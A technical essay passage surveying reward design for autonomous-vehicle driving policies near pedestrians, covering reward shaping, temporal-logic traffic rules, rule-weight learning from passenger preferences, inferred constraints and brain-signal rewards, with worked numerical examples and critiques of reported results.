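If the potential is zero at the end of every drive, all drives from the same starting state receive the same extra total, so the best policy stays the same. For example, a potential of $-v^2/d$ would take points away as the car enters a risky situation and return them as it leaves. The policy gets early feedback about the risk but earns no extra reward by repeating the manoeuvre. A badly chosen potential may still slow learning.

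Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Multiplying the entire reward by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extended these results in 2022 by characterising all the transformations that preserve the best policies.

Weights that depend on the scene don't have this guarantee. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb while a car drives from 40 to 20 metres away, and a rule raises the safety weight from 0.05 to 0.31. With the assumed constants, this reduces the total reward by about 18 points for a car driving at 10 m/s and about 7 points for one driving at 4 m/s. If both cars started and finished the stretch at the same speed, a potential would change their total rewards by the same amount, apart from discounting.

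The rules are meant to create this difference, since the designer wants the slower car to score higher. But this also means the weights define good driving rather than only helping the policy learn it sooner. If a weight is wrong, longer training won't correct it and will probably fit the policy more closely to the mistake.

Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes and keeping any shaping separate. By that standard, the penalty for driving fast near a pedestrian is shaping, since the outcome that matters is whether the car hurts or frightens someone. But they also list obeying the law among the things a driving reward should measure, which can include a rule about crosswalks. A designer could move the rules into a potential-based shaping term and let an unweighted collision penalty set the trade-off. The rules might then help the policy learn caution sooner, but they would no longer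 determine how cautious it should end up.

### Can a policy choose its own weights?

The program computes the weights from the car's own camera, so the policy can influence them by where and when it drives. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers had noticed them and removed them by tuning the reward. They found a subtler loophole in the racing game, where the reward favoured the centre of the track, so cars stayed there and missed the fastest line.

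Under the soft-logic reward, a parked car earns nothing whatever the weights are, so a car can't gain reward by parking where the view is favourable. It has to move while the weights favour speed. It could, for example, creep forward until the crosswalk drops below the lower edge of the image. If the program then finds no crosswalk and an empty lane, the open-road rule sets the speed weight to about a third, even though someone may still be crossing beside the bumper. The trained policy stopped 3 to 4 metres away on average, so it probably didn't do this often.

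A more worrying possibility is that the car learns to hurry past a waiting pedestrian. At a fully visible crossing with someone on the kerb and nobody on the crosswalk, the speed weight is 0.32 and the safety weight is zero. The last 20 metres are then worth about 12.8 points. If the car lets the person cross and drives on ten seconds later, discounting at 0.99 per step reduces those points to about 4.7. Real pedestrians often stay on the kerb when a car doesn't slow down, so a fast approach could keep the crosswalk clear and the speed weight high. This tactic would fail in the simulated scenario, where a pedestrian steps out as the car approaches. A policy trained among more timid pedestrians might learn it.

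Away from a crosswalk, a policy that also steered could keep a pedestrian out of the centre strip of the image, where the pedestrian-ahead rule applies.

Knox and colleagues suggest testing for loopholes by taking a recorded drive with suspicious behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two scores. Asodia and colleagues could apply this test to the recorded drive in which the car briefly set off while the crosswalk was occupied. If removing the false start lowered the score, the reward had encouraged it.

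Computing the weights from the simulator's exact positions would fix the missed detections and prevent the policy from gaining points by losing sight of a pedestrian or crosswalk. One of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in detail already uses such information to set the desired speed during training. This approach wouldn't work on ordinary recordings from real streets, which don't contain everyone's exact position. It also wouldn't stop a car from hurrying past someone at the kerb, because that person isn't on the crosswalk.

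## Pedestrian traffic law as reward, tested on recorded crossings

The soft-logic rules change how much safety counts, but none requires the car to yield, as traffic law does. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote that duty into the reward in *Traffic Rule-Embedded Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles in Pedestrian-Vehicle Conflicts* and tested the trained policy on car-pedestrian encounters recorded in Shanghai. The policy committed no yielding violations, compared with 102 by the human drivers.

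### A rule with a clock

A car 3 metres from an occupied crosswalk may be stopping or about to drive through, and a single image often doesn't show which. A rule about yielding therefore has to cover a stretch of time. Temporal logic, a formal language for such rules, adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

Linear temporal logic, the simplest version, describes the order of events without measuring time. In *Let Hybrid A\* Path Planner Obey Traffic Rules*, Li, Patel and Büskens (2024) used it to write the reward for a policy that decides when to change lanes, and tested the system on real hardware. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "within eight seconds". Signal temporal logic also handles measured quantities, such as "at least 1 metre away", and has a robustness score that is positive if a drive satisfies the rule and negative if it violates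 it. The wider the margin, the further the score is from zero.

Take the rule that a car must stay at least 1 metre short of the crosswalk until the pedestrian has left its lane, which has to happen within eight seconds. Let $d$ be the distance in metres from the front bumper to the crosswalk, negative once the bumper is past the edge. Let $c$ be how far the pedestrian has walked beyond the lane, negative while they are still in it. From the moment the pedestrian enters the lane, the rule is

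$$\varphi = (d \ge 1)\;\,\mathcal{U}_{[0,8]}\;(c \ge 0)$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". Its robustness is

$$\rho = \max_{0\le i\le 8}\;\min\Big(c_i,\;\min_{j<i}\,(d_j-1)\Big)$$

The robustness is the highest score over all seconds $i$, each treated as the moment the lane is called clear. The score for a second is the smaller of two margins: how far the pedestrian is out of the lane by then, and how much more than the required metre the car had kept at its closest point before then.

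In this invented example, a pedestrian crosses a 3.5-metre lane at 1.5 m/s. Two cars approach at 8 m/s. One brakes and waits, and the other keeps going.

| Seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian beyond the lane, $c$ | −3.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Waiting car, $d$ | 12 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Steady car, $d$ | 12 | 4 | −4 | −12 | −20 | −28 |

The best choice for the waiting car is second 4. By then the pedestrian is 2.5 metres clear and the car has kept at least 2 metres more than required, so the robustness is 2. The best choice for the steady car is second 2, when the pedestrian is still half a metre inside the lane, and the robustness is −0.5.

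The steady car's score of −0.5 is mild, given that the car reaches the crosswalk after 1.5 seconds and, if it is driving in the middle of the lane, hits the pedestrian at 8 m/s. Checking positions ten times a second instead of once lowers the score only to about −1.1. With once-a-second checks, a faster car that braked hard and stopped after two seconds with its bumper at the edge of the crosswalk would also get −0.5, although it touched nobody. Robustness measures how far the positions were from satisfying the rule, not how much harm was done, so a reward built on it still needs a collision penalty.

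The time limit causes a further problem. If an elderly pedestrian needs nine seconds to cross the lane, the car violates the rule however long it waits. Such a mistake is easy to miss when a formula reads well in English. A better version would drop the deadline and require only that the car stay back while the pedestrian is in the lane.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Ten metres beyond the crosswalk, the current image shows an open road whether the car yielded or drove through, even though the robustness differs. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the reward (the Markov property). Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) point out in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* that robustness breaks this assumption, and warn that learning can then become unstable or fail.

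One remedy is to give the policy its recent history. For an eight-second rule at ten steps a second, that means 80 past states at every step, and longer rules need more. Bozkurt and colleagues instead translate the rule into a small automaton with clocks. For yielding, the automaton might record that the car has waited 3.2 seconds for a pedestrian, or that the car has already broken the rule. The policy receives this record along with its usual input, and the reward depends only on these two. They report that, in simulated tasks, their policies satisfied the rules more often than policies trained on robustness. Such a record could also include that a pedestrian disappeared behind a van two seconds ago, which the soft-logic policy could not remember.

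They also decline to maximise average robustness, because a policy can raise its average while violating the rule more often. Suppose one policy always yields with 1 metre to spare. Another yields with 3 metres to spare in six encounters out of ten and violates the rule by 1 metre in the other four. The second policy has the higher average, 1.4 against 1, but is worse for pedestrians. Capping the credit for extra distance would remove most of the incentive to accept violations in exchange for larger margins elsewhere.

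Robustness also depends only on the worst margin, so a metre of distance and a metre of the pedestrian's progress count equally unless the designer puts weights inside the formula. A program can learn these weights from people's judgements.

### Three duties taken from the law

Fu and colleagues divided the pedestrian provisions in traffic laws and standards into three duties: yielding, slowing and braking. Article 47 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, for example, separates the first two, requiring drivers to slow down at a crosswalk and to stop if someone is crossing.

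Conditions informed by metric temporal logic determine when each duty applies, and the reward then includes a soft term for it. "Soft" means that the policy can breach the duty and lose points, whereas a hard constraint would rule the breach out. The abstract, from which all the results here come, doesn't give the formulas, the thresholds, the learning algorithm or the number of conflicts. A reward of this general kind could be

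$$r_t = r^{\text{base}}_t - \lambda_{\text{yield}}\, b^{\text{yield}}_t - \lambda_{\text{slow}}\, b^{\text{slow}}_t - \lambda_{\text{brake}}\, b^{\text{brake}}_t$$

Here $r^{\text{base}}$ covers collisions, comfort and progress. Each $b$ is the size of a breach and is zero unless the duty applies, and each $\lambda$ is the penalty weight for that breach.

In this form, the collision penalty can keep its full size when no rule applies, which avoids the unpenalized collisions possible under the soft-logic weights. But someone still has to choose the size of each penalty, and yielding gives the car a higher reward only if the penalty for driving through exceeds what the car gains by not waiting.

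### What the policy did at the Shanghai crossings

The recordings come from the *Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study*, in which 60 licensed drivers drove 161,055 km in five instrumented cars between December 2012 and December 2015. They include 3,256 conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians. Fu and colleagues rebuilt crossing conflicts from the recordings and had their policy control the car. They compared the policy with the human drivers' recorded trajectories and with a policy trained only to avoid collisions.

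Their main safety measure is time-integrated time to collision, which adds up how far the time to collision falls below a threshold, and for how long. With a threshold of $\tau^*$ seconds and time steps of length $\Delta t$, the usual formula is

$$\text{TIT} = \sum_{t:\ 0<\text{TTC}_t<\tau^*} (\tau^* - \text{TTC}_t)\,\Delta t$$

With a threshold of 3 seconds, one second spent at a time to collision of 2 seconds adds 1 to the total. Half a second at a time to collision of 1 second also adds 1, though most people would find it far more frightening. Unlike a count of near misses, the measure distinguishes a brief dip below the threshold from a long one.

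The rule-trained policy's total was 37.5 per cent lower than the human drivers' and 32.2 per cent lower than the collision-only policy's. If both percentages refer to the same set of conflicts, a human total of 100 would correspond to 62.5 for the rule-trained policy and about 92 for the collision-only policy. Most of the improvement over human driving would then come from adding the rules rather than from replacing the driver with a trained policy.

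The collision-only policy also had seven collisions, while the rule-trained policy had none. If the two were equally likely to crash, one of them would have all seven collisions about one time in 64, so luck in the test encounters probably doesn't explain the difference. Luck in training still may, because the abstract doesn't mention repeated training runs. With no collisions in $n$ conflicts, the 95 per cent confidence limit on the rule-trained policy's true collision rate is roughly $3/n$, which is 3 per cent for 100 conflicts and 0.75 per cent for 400.

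The comparison with human drivers is probably too favourable. An encounter usually enters a collection of conflicts because it went badly, and a different driver in the same encounter would tend to do better. The test also leaves out the thousands of uneventful crossings where the human drivers slowed down in good time. This selection favours the collision-only policy just as much, so the 32.2 per cent is the more informative of the two figures.

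Yielding violations fell from 102 to zero, but the reward penalised failing to yield, and the count presumably uses the same definition. The fall therefore shows that the policy learned the rule it was trained on. The human drivers had never seen that definition, and a traffic officer might have let some of the 102 violations pass. Fewer collisions and a lower time-integrated measure are better evidence for the rules, since neither depends on the definition of yielding.

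### What each duty contributed

Fu and colleagues also removed the rules one at a time. They found that the yielding rule was essential for reducing safety-critical failures. The slowing rule helped the policy anticipate risk earlier, and the braking rule made its control smoother.

A policy with a yielding rule but no slowing rule can obey by braking hard at the last moment, which is legal but unpleasant for everyone. A slowing rule penalises the policy earlier in the approach, so it doesn't have to learn to slow down from penalties that come seconds later. The effect of the braking rule is less obvious, because a rule about braking might be expected to produce more abrupt stops. Perhaps it penalises late or excessive braking, or gives the policy a clearer signal about when to start braking.

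This result is more orderly than that of the soft-logic ablation, in which a policy with four rules crashed far more often than one with two. This may be partly because separate penalties interfere with each other less than shared weights do. But here too, removing a rule changes the balance of the reward as well as the knowledge it encodes.

The policy also braked earlier and left safer lateral clearance, so it adjusted more than its speed, unlike the braking-only policy of Asodia and colleagues. The abstract doesn't mention pedestrians hidden by other vehicles. Of the three duties, only slowing could plausibly help with them, and only if the rule applies at every crosswalk, even when nobody is in sight.

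### Would the pedestrian have waited?

In a recorded crossing, the pedestrian was responding to one particular driver. When a policy takes over the car, the simulator can either replay the pedestrian's recorded path or use a model that reacts to the new car. Fu and colleagues don't specify in their abstract which they used. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) had earlier used the same Shanghai data in *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment*. They selected nearly 400 conflicts from 8,000 trips and re-ran the crossings with a virtual automated car in place of each recorded vehicle. This suggests that Fu and colleagues used replay, though their method may have been different.

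Replaying recorded pedestrians can create collisions that wouldn't happen in real traffic. Suppose the human driver was 20 metres from the crosswalk and kept going at 10 m/s. The pedestrian let the car pass and stepped into the lane just behind it, half a second after its front bumper reached the crosswalk. A policy that drives the same approach at 7 m/s reaches the crosswalk almost a second later than the human did, and the replayed pedestrian, still following the recorded path, walks into the side of the car. A real person would have waited. A car that stops for the pedestrian avoids this artificial collision, so replay could have added to the collision-only policy's seven collisions without affecting the rule-trained policy's count.

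Replaying recorded pedestrians can also hide collisions. If a pedestrian jumped back from the human driver's car, the replayed pedestrian jumps back too, which can prevent a collision the policy would otherwise have caused. Someone who stayed on the kerb because the human driver didn't yield will stay there even when the policy yields. The car then waits for a person who never crosses, and looks less efficient than it would on a real street.

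The effect could raise or lower the 37.5 per cent, depending on how many pedestrians waited, hurried or retreated in the recordings. The 102 human violations are unaffected, because those drivers actually met those pedestrians. Pedestrians that react to the car would give a better test, provided they react as people do. In a doctoral thesis, Wang (2026) replaced CARLA's rule-based pedestrian with a more human-like one, and the car's braking became smoother.

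Fu and colleagues also stress-tested the policy by perturbing the conflicts, and evaluated it on three public datasets. The abstract doesn't include separate figures for either test or the names of the datasets. Perturbation could mean that a pedestrian starts half a second earlier or walks faster. This would show whether the policy depends on exact timing, but replayed pedestrians still wouldn't respond to the car. Tests on other datasets are potentially more valuable, because streets and habits differ between cities and the Shanghai recordings are more than ten years old. Collision counts for the rule-based and collision-only policies on each dataset would show whether the rules still give an advantage.

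### How many metres is "yield"?

Laws rarely give the numbers a formula needs. In the invented example, the waiting car had a robustness of 2 because the rule required 1 metre. If the rule had required 5 metres, the same drive would score −0.5 and count as a violation. The number of human violations in any such study depends on how researchers choose these numbers.

The same group addressed vague phrases such as "not impede" in *From Ambiguity to Precision* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, July 2026). They wrote the rules in metric temporal logic and filled in missing values from 26 regulatory documents issued by ten countries and organisations. They drew plausible ranges for the thresholds from dangerous events recorded at six intersections in three Chinese cities. A genetic algorithm then searched those ranges by testing combinations of thresholds in simulations of the recorded events, keeping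 the best and mixing them to make new ones.

Shi and colleagues report that a planner with the tuned rules improved safety by more than 90 per cent relative to human drivers, without losing efficiency or comfort. Adding the rules to existing planners also reduced collision risk on two established benchmarks, CommonRoad and INTERACTION. The most influential thresholds concerned turning ranges, safety margins in time, and distances along the road. The results are for planners at intersections, and the abstract has no separate figure for pedestrians.

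Tuning thresholds this way is sensible engineering, but it changes the rule. The threshold that gives a planner the best simulated outcome isn't necessarily the one a court would read into the law, and a different planner might need a different threshold. In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed formal checks that a rule written in metric temporal logic keeps the meaning of the legal text. These checks can catch errors such as a misplaced "until", but they can't supply a distance that the law doesn't specify.

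Shi and Wang (2025), in *Digitizing traffic rules to guide automated vehicle trajectory planning*, reviewed rules from six countries and regions and tested some of them on left turns. They found that adding safety constraints doesn't necessarily improve performance, especially when the constraints use static values. Safety distances that change with the situation worked better. For a crosswalk, this suggests replacing the fixed 1 metre margin with one that grows with the car's speed.

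### Predicting a violation on the motorway

A penalty given only when the car breaks a rule may come too late, because the mistake happened several seconds earlier. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this with a critic, a network that learns to estimate future reward. The reward is the robustness of three German motorway rules written in signal temporal logic. A conventional planner proposes trajectories, and the critic's estimates help it choose among them. For example, a car may start overtaking legally but still be overtaking when it reaches a no-overtaking sign. A critic that has learned this can assign a lower value to starting to overtake.

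The experiments used 100 scenarios based on drone recordings of German motorways, with no-overtaking signs added. The scenarios contain no pedestrians, so the study provides no evidence about pedestrian safety. It reports training curves and maps of the critic's estimates but no count of violations, which makes it hard to judge how much the critic improved compliance on the motorway.

The same approach could work at a crosswalk, where the critic would predict that a car approaching at 14 m/s won't be able to yield if someone steps out. But unlike the position of a road sign, whether a pedestrian will cross isn't known in advance. The critic would have to learn how often people step out, and the accuracy of its estimates would depend on how closely the pedestrians in its training data resemble those the car meets.

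## Rule weights and rules learned from people

The soft-logic rules determine when safety should count for more, and six coefficients, which Asodia and colleagues set by hand, determine how much more. Few people could say whether a rule about hidden crosswalks deserves a coefficient of 0.4 or 0.9, but most can watch two drives and say which they prefer. A program can then search for weights that reproduce their choices. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) did this for a pedestrian crossing and a stop sign in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*. In their method, no choice of weights can rank a drive that breaks the rule above one that obeys it.

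### Weights inside a rule

Weighted signal temporal logic adjusts a drive's robustness, the signed score for how well it satisfies a rule, by multiplying the parts of the rule by positive numbers before combining them. For two rules joined by "and", the weighted robustness is

$$r = \min(w_1 r_1,\; w_2 r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the margins by which the drive satisfies each rule. "Or" takes the larger value instead of the smaller. "Always" takes the lowest value over time and can have a different weight for each time step, so the margin early in an approach can count differently from the margin at the end.

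Suppose one rule requires the car to stop at least 1 metre short of an occupied crosswalk, and another limits it to 8 m/s over the last 20 metres. On a brisk drive, the car peaks at 7 m/s and stops 5 metres short, so its margins are 4 for distance and 1 for speed. On a gentle drive, it peaks at 4 m/s and stops 2.5 metres short, with margins of 1.5 and 4. On a third drive, it peaks at 3 m/s but stops only half a metre short, with margins of −0.5 and 5.

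| Weights (distance, speed) | Brisk | Gentle | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2, 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 1, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

The weights change the order of the two legal drives, but the drive that stops too close still ranks below both. Multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign. The minimum of two margins, used for "and", is positive only if both are positive, and similar reasoning covers "or", "always" and "until". The weights therefore affect how strongly a drive satisfies or violates the whole formula, but not whether it satisfies it.

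If a rule requires exact equality, such as "the speed is zero", its best possible robustness is zero, which doesn't show whether the car obeyed. Karagulle and colleagues replace the speed condition with a signal that is plus infinity when the car has stopped and minus infinity when it hasn't.

Under "and", lowering a rule's weight gives that rule more influence over the scores of legal drives, which is the opposite of how the reward weights in earlier sections work. With equal weights, the speed rule determines the brisk drive's score. In the second row of the table, the distance rule has the lower weight and determines that score instead.

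The guarantee also applies only when drives are ranked by this score alone. If a designer added the score to an ordinary reward, a speed bonus could outweigh a violation. With weights of 0.2 and 1, the gentle drive scores only 0.4 more than the one that stops too close, so an extra 0.5 for arriving sooner would put the second drive ahead.

### From comparisons to weights

Suppose a passenger prefers the brisk drive to the gentle one. If the speed weight is 1, any distance weight below two-thirds reproduces that choice. Another comparison may narrow the range. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the drives rank, so the search only needs to consider weights between 0 and 1.

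Karagulle and colleagues look for weights that reproduce as many choices as possible. Their simplest method draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best. They also tried following the gradient of a smoothed version of the problem, but this was slower and didn't converge in reasonable time for the pedestrian rule.

If the passenger prefers the drive that stops too close, no positive weights can reproduce that choice. The program fails on that comparison and fits the others as closely as possible. So a passenger can't make the ranking favour illegal driving, however often they choose it.

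A similar search could set the soft-logic coefficients. For a recorded drive with known truth values, the total reward is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\alpha_i A_i + \sum_{i=1}^{3}\beta_i B_i + M$$

where $A_i$ is the discounted speed reward credited to speed rule $i$ when its coefficient is 1, $B_i$ is the corresponding total for safety rule $i$, and $M$ is the smoothness total. Every comparison then gives a simple linear condition on six numbers, which is much easier to solve than a formula full of minimums. But nothing in this sum keeps illegal drives at the bottom. If people mostly chose fast drives, the fitted safety coefficients could fall close to zero.

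### Eight people, a crossing and a stop sign

Karagulle and colleagues simulated 100 rule-abiding drives for each scenario and arranged them into 50 pairs. Eight people aged 25 to 35, six of them men, chose the drive they preferred in each pair. The researchers fitted weights to 35 of each person's choices and tested them on the remaining 15, repeating this with ten random splits.

They compared their method with two standard methods that don't include the rule. The Bradley–Terry model gives each drive a score, and the higher a drive's score relative to another's, the more likely people are to choose it. A support vector machine learns a boundary between preferred and rejected drives. Both used each drive's unweighted robustness and a summary of how quickly its signals varied. The table gives the share of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

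| Method | Pedestrian crossing | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted rule, random search | 91.4% | 77.0% |
| Weighted rule, gradient search | Not tested | 72.4% |
| Bradley–Terry | 88.4% | 75.7% |
| Support vector machine | 88.7% | 76.7% |

At the crossing, the weighted rule predicted about 13.7 of 15 choices correctly and the support vector machine about 13.3. With eight people and overlapping splits, that difference could easily be due to chance. Still, restricting the model to the structure of a traffic rule didn't make its predictions noticeably worse.

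In the stop sign scenario, participants answered the same questions twice, and every method was less accurate at predicting participants whose answers were less consistent. A fair amount of the error in this scenario probably came from people changing their minds.

The safety test used only the stop sign and one participant. Karagulle and colleagues paired legal drives with illegal ones and checked which drive each method ranked higher. After training on legal drives alone, the weighted rule ranked the legal drive higher in all 100 pairs, while Bradley–Terry did so in 40 per cent and the support vector machine in 31 per cent. The weighted rule's result follows from the mathematics, so it mainly confirms that the program works. The baseline results are more informative because both are below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

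Extrapolation could explain this. Someone who likes the car to stop near the line prefers a smaller margin among legal drives, and a model that continues the trend will rank a negative margin, which is a violation, even higher. Adding 50 pairs of legal and illegal drives to the training data raised Bradley–Terry to 87 per cent and the support vector machine to 100 per cent on new pairs, but neither baseline guarantees the right order for a kind of violation that isn't in its training data.

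### The formula starts with a visible pedestrian

Karagulle and colleagues wrote the rule for the crossing as

$$\varphi = \Box\Big[(p \wedge x \le x_{\text{cross}}) \Rightarrow \big((x \le x_{\text{cross}})\;\mathcal{U}\;\neg p\big) \wedge (v \le v_{\text{lim}})\Big]$$

Here $\Box$ means "always", $p$ means that a pedestrian is present, $x$ is the car's position, $x_{\text{cross}}$ is the position of the crosswalk and $v$ is the car's speed. If a pedestrian is present and the car hasn't passed the crosswalk, it must stay behind the crosswalk until the pedestrian has gone, and it must keep to the speed limit $v_{\text{lim}}$.

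When no pedestrian is present, the "if" part is false, so the rule holds automatically. Because $p$ is either plus or minus infinity, the rule's robustness at that moment is plus infinity. "Always" takes the lowest value over the drive, so these moments never affect the score, whatever the weights. A passenger therefore can't use this formula to teach the car to slow down beside a parked van before anyone appears.

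On a real car, $p$ would presumably come from the camera. If the camera missed a pedestrian for the whole approach, the drive would get an infinite score, higher than any drive in which the camera detected the pedestrian and the car yielded. Legal drives are therefore guaranteed to outrank illegal ones only if the signals are correct. The soft-logic reward has a hidden-crosswalk rule for this situation, and a designer could add one here, such as a limit on speed whenever a vehicle blocks the view.

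### Asking fewer questions and searching exactly

Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 comparisons could overwhelm participants. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore had a program choose each question in light of the previous answers. It starts with a finite set of candidate weights, all equally likely, and uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict a person's choice between drives $A$ and $B$:

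$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

In the invented example, if the distance weight is 0.2 and the speed weight is 1, the passenger has a 62 per cent chance of preferring the brisk drive to the gentle one. If the weights are swapped, the chance is 35 per cent. If these are the only two candidates and the passenger chooses the brisk drive, the probability of the first pair of weights rises from 50 to 64 per cent. The program then selects the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

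People experienced the drives in an immersive simulator, in one scenario with a pedestrian crossing and another with an overtaking manoeuvre. Predictions from the learned weights matched 94 per cent of their answers in training and 79 per cent in validation, or 86 per cent for high-confidence predictions. The drop suggests that the weights were partly fitted to individual answers rather than stable preferences.

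Random search may also miss the best weights. In a formula with several layers, the weights multiply one another, which makes an exact search very hard. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) takes logarithms to turn these products into sums. Logarithms require positive numbers, so the method first removes every branch of the calculation whose sign differs from that of the final score, since such a branch can't determine the result whatever its weight. For example, if a car has to stop at some point in the next three seconds and does so in the third, the failures in the first two seconds don't affect its positive score.

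The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which existing software can solve exactly given enough time. The experiments used a simulated robot moving between regions and rankings of Formula 1 cars at Monza. Neither involved pedestrians. For cars that finished the race, the new method ordered 92.9 per cent of the training pairs correctly, compared with 86.7 per cent for random search. On the 2025 race, which neither method had used in training, the new method scored 81.7 per cent and random search 82.5 per cent. When cars that retired or didn't start were included, the new method did better on both the training pairs and the 2025 race. Fitting past answers more closely doesn't reliably improve predictions of new ones, and a passenger's 50 comparisons would be even easier to overfit than several years of race results.

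### Rules inferred from what drivers avoid

Preference learning adjusts the weights of an existing rule, while inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover the constraints themselves from expert behaviour. If expert drivers never make a move that would get them to their destination sooner, the algorithm can infer that a rule probably forbids it.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Deane and Ray (2025) infer such constraints as readable logical rules with weights. In the related system described in their companion paper, *Symplex* (2025), a reinforcement learner finds the best policy under the current reward, and the system picks out an action that the policy favours but the experts don't take. An inductive logic program generalises from that example to a rule. The reward then penalises whatever the rule forbids, and the process repeats.

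In the traffic simulator SUMO, the system learned that a car must stay on the road and must not enter a junction on a red light. In new demonstrations, drivers briefly left the road to avoid a pothole. The system added a rule against driving into the pothole and gave it a larger penalty than the rule against leaving the road, so the car left the road, passed the pothole and returned. If the ban on leaving the road had been absolute, the car would have been stuck.

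None of the rules reported in *Symplex* concerns pedestrians. Deane's thesis, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, adds tests in the game Pacman and a user study of the interface people use to correct the rules.

At a hidden crossing, this approach could learn both the rule and its weight. If careful drivers always slow down beside a van that hides a crosswalk, while the learner would drive at 50 km/h, the difference could lead to a rule against driving fast there. The program would still need a predicate such as Occludes(Y, A) to express that rule.

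The penalties are less convincing, because newer constraints get larger ones regardless of their importance. Suppose the system first learns not to enter an occupied crosswalk, with a penalty of 1, and later learns not to stop inside a junction, with a penalty of 2. A car leaving a junction towards an occupied crosswalk would then be penalised less for entering the crosswalk than for stopping in the junction. The rules are readable, so a reviewer could spot the problem, but they would have to notice the conflict between rules as well as read each one.

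Human demonstrations also contain violations, like the 102 failures to yield by the drivers in Shanghai. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, tested a related method on a simple navigation task. The learned rule closely matched the true forbidden area, with an overlap of 0.86 out of 1. They describe the method as robust when some demonstrators ignore the constraint. But the rule's lower limit more than doubled, from 6.2 to 13.8, when the share of demonstrations from such agents rose from 10 to 30 per cent. If a third of drivers fail to yield at a particular crossing, a learned rule may well treat driving through as normal.

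### A reward predicted from brain signals

A system can also learn a reward from people without written rules. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured drivers' brain activity with scalp electrodes. They looked for a peak called P3, which appears about 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected event.

Zhuang and colleagues recruited 32 people and analysed data from 20, excluding the rest because of motion sickness or insufficient engagement. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and drove in CARLA behind a car that braked without warning. The researchers then trained a network to predict from segmented images whether a scene would produce a strong response. Its predictions were right 82 per cent of the time, on data balanced so that guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time in training.

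At each step, the driving reward subtracts the predicted probability of a strong response. It also rewards keeping a suitable gap, penalizes standing still and subtracts 100 for a collision. The response signal comes from people, but the designers choose its weight. Before discounting, a hundred steps with a predicted probability of 1 carry the same total penalty as one collision.

The comparison with ordinary preference learning used a reward model trained on 2,000 choices between two-second clips, which took three people about ten hours in total to make. Zhuang and colleagues trained five policies with different random seeds for each method and tested them in a town they hadn't trained in. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for collisions.

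| Reward or method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Imitation of human drivers | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Reward from human preferences | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Reward from predicted brain signals | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

If the ranges are standard deviations over the five training runs, the brain-signal policies clearly beat standard reinforcement learning at emergency braking. Their 13-point lead over the preference-trained policies has a standard error of about 22 points, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of human feedback is better. The left-turn difference of 8 points is similarly uncertain.

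The hazard was the car in front in the braking test and oncoming traffic in the left-turn test, so neither gives evidence about pedestrians. Zhuang and colleagues also say their predictor is specific to its scenario. A parked van probably wouldn't produce much of a P3 response until somebody stepped out from behind it. A written rule about hidden crossings can take effect earlier, because its author has already thought about who might be there.

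### What passengers can say about pedestrians' risk

In the crossing study, participants compared drives that already satisfied the rule. Their answers show which legal way of yielding they liked best, and they may have cared mainly about smoothness or delay. A passenger feels hard braking but not what a pedestrian on the crosswalk feels as a car approaches at 7 m/s.

The interests of passengers and pedestrians often coincide, since early, gentle braking is comfortable for passengers and reassures pedestrians. They conflict when the passenger is in a hurry. Karagulle and colleagues mention that drivers sometimes prefer to roll through a stop sign, and in the 2025 follow-up they warn that learning from people who can't reliably judge safety could be fatal. Their method makes the rule override the preference, but above the rule's thresholds only the passenger's preference counts. For example,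 if the law permits stopping 1 metre from a pedestrian and the passenger prefers that, the learned formula will score such a stop highly.

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues) describes such decisions as trade-offs between collective norms and personal objectives. A passenger's comparisons are good evidence about the passenger's personal objectives, but poor evidence about how much risk a stranger should bear so that the passenger arrives ten seconds earlier.

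Researchers could put people at the kerb in virtual reality and ask them to compare the same drives. The weight search would work unchanged, but it maximises the number of choices it reproduces, so 40 answers from passengers would usually outweigh 10 from pedestrians. The number of people asked in each group would become another weight that is easy to overlook. It would probably be better to use the pedestrians' answers to set the minimum distance and the speed limit in the rule, then let passengers choose among the drives that satisfy it.

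## Ranking the rules, or blocking the action, instead of weighting

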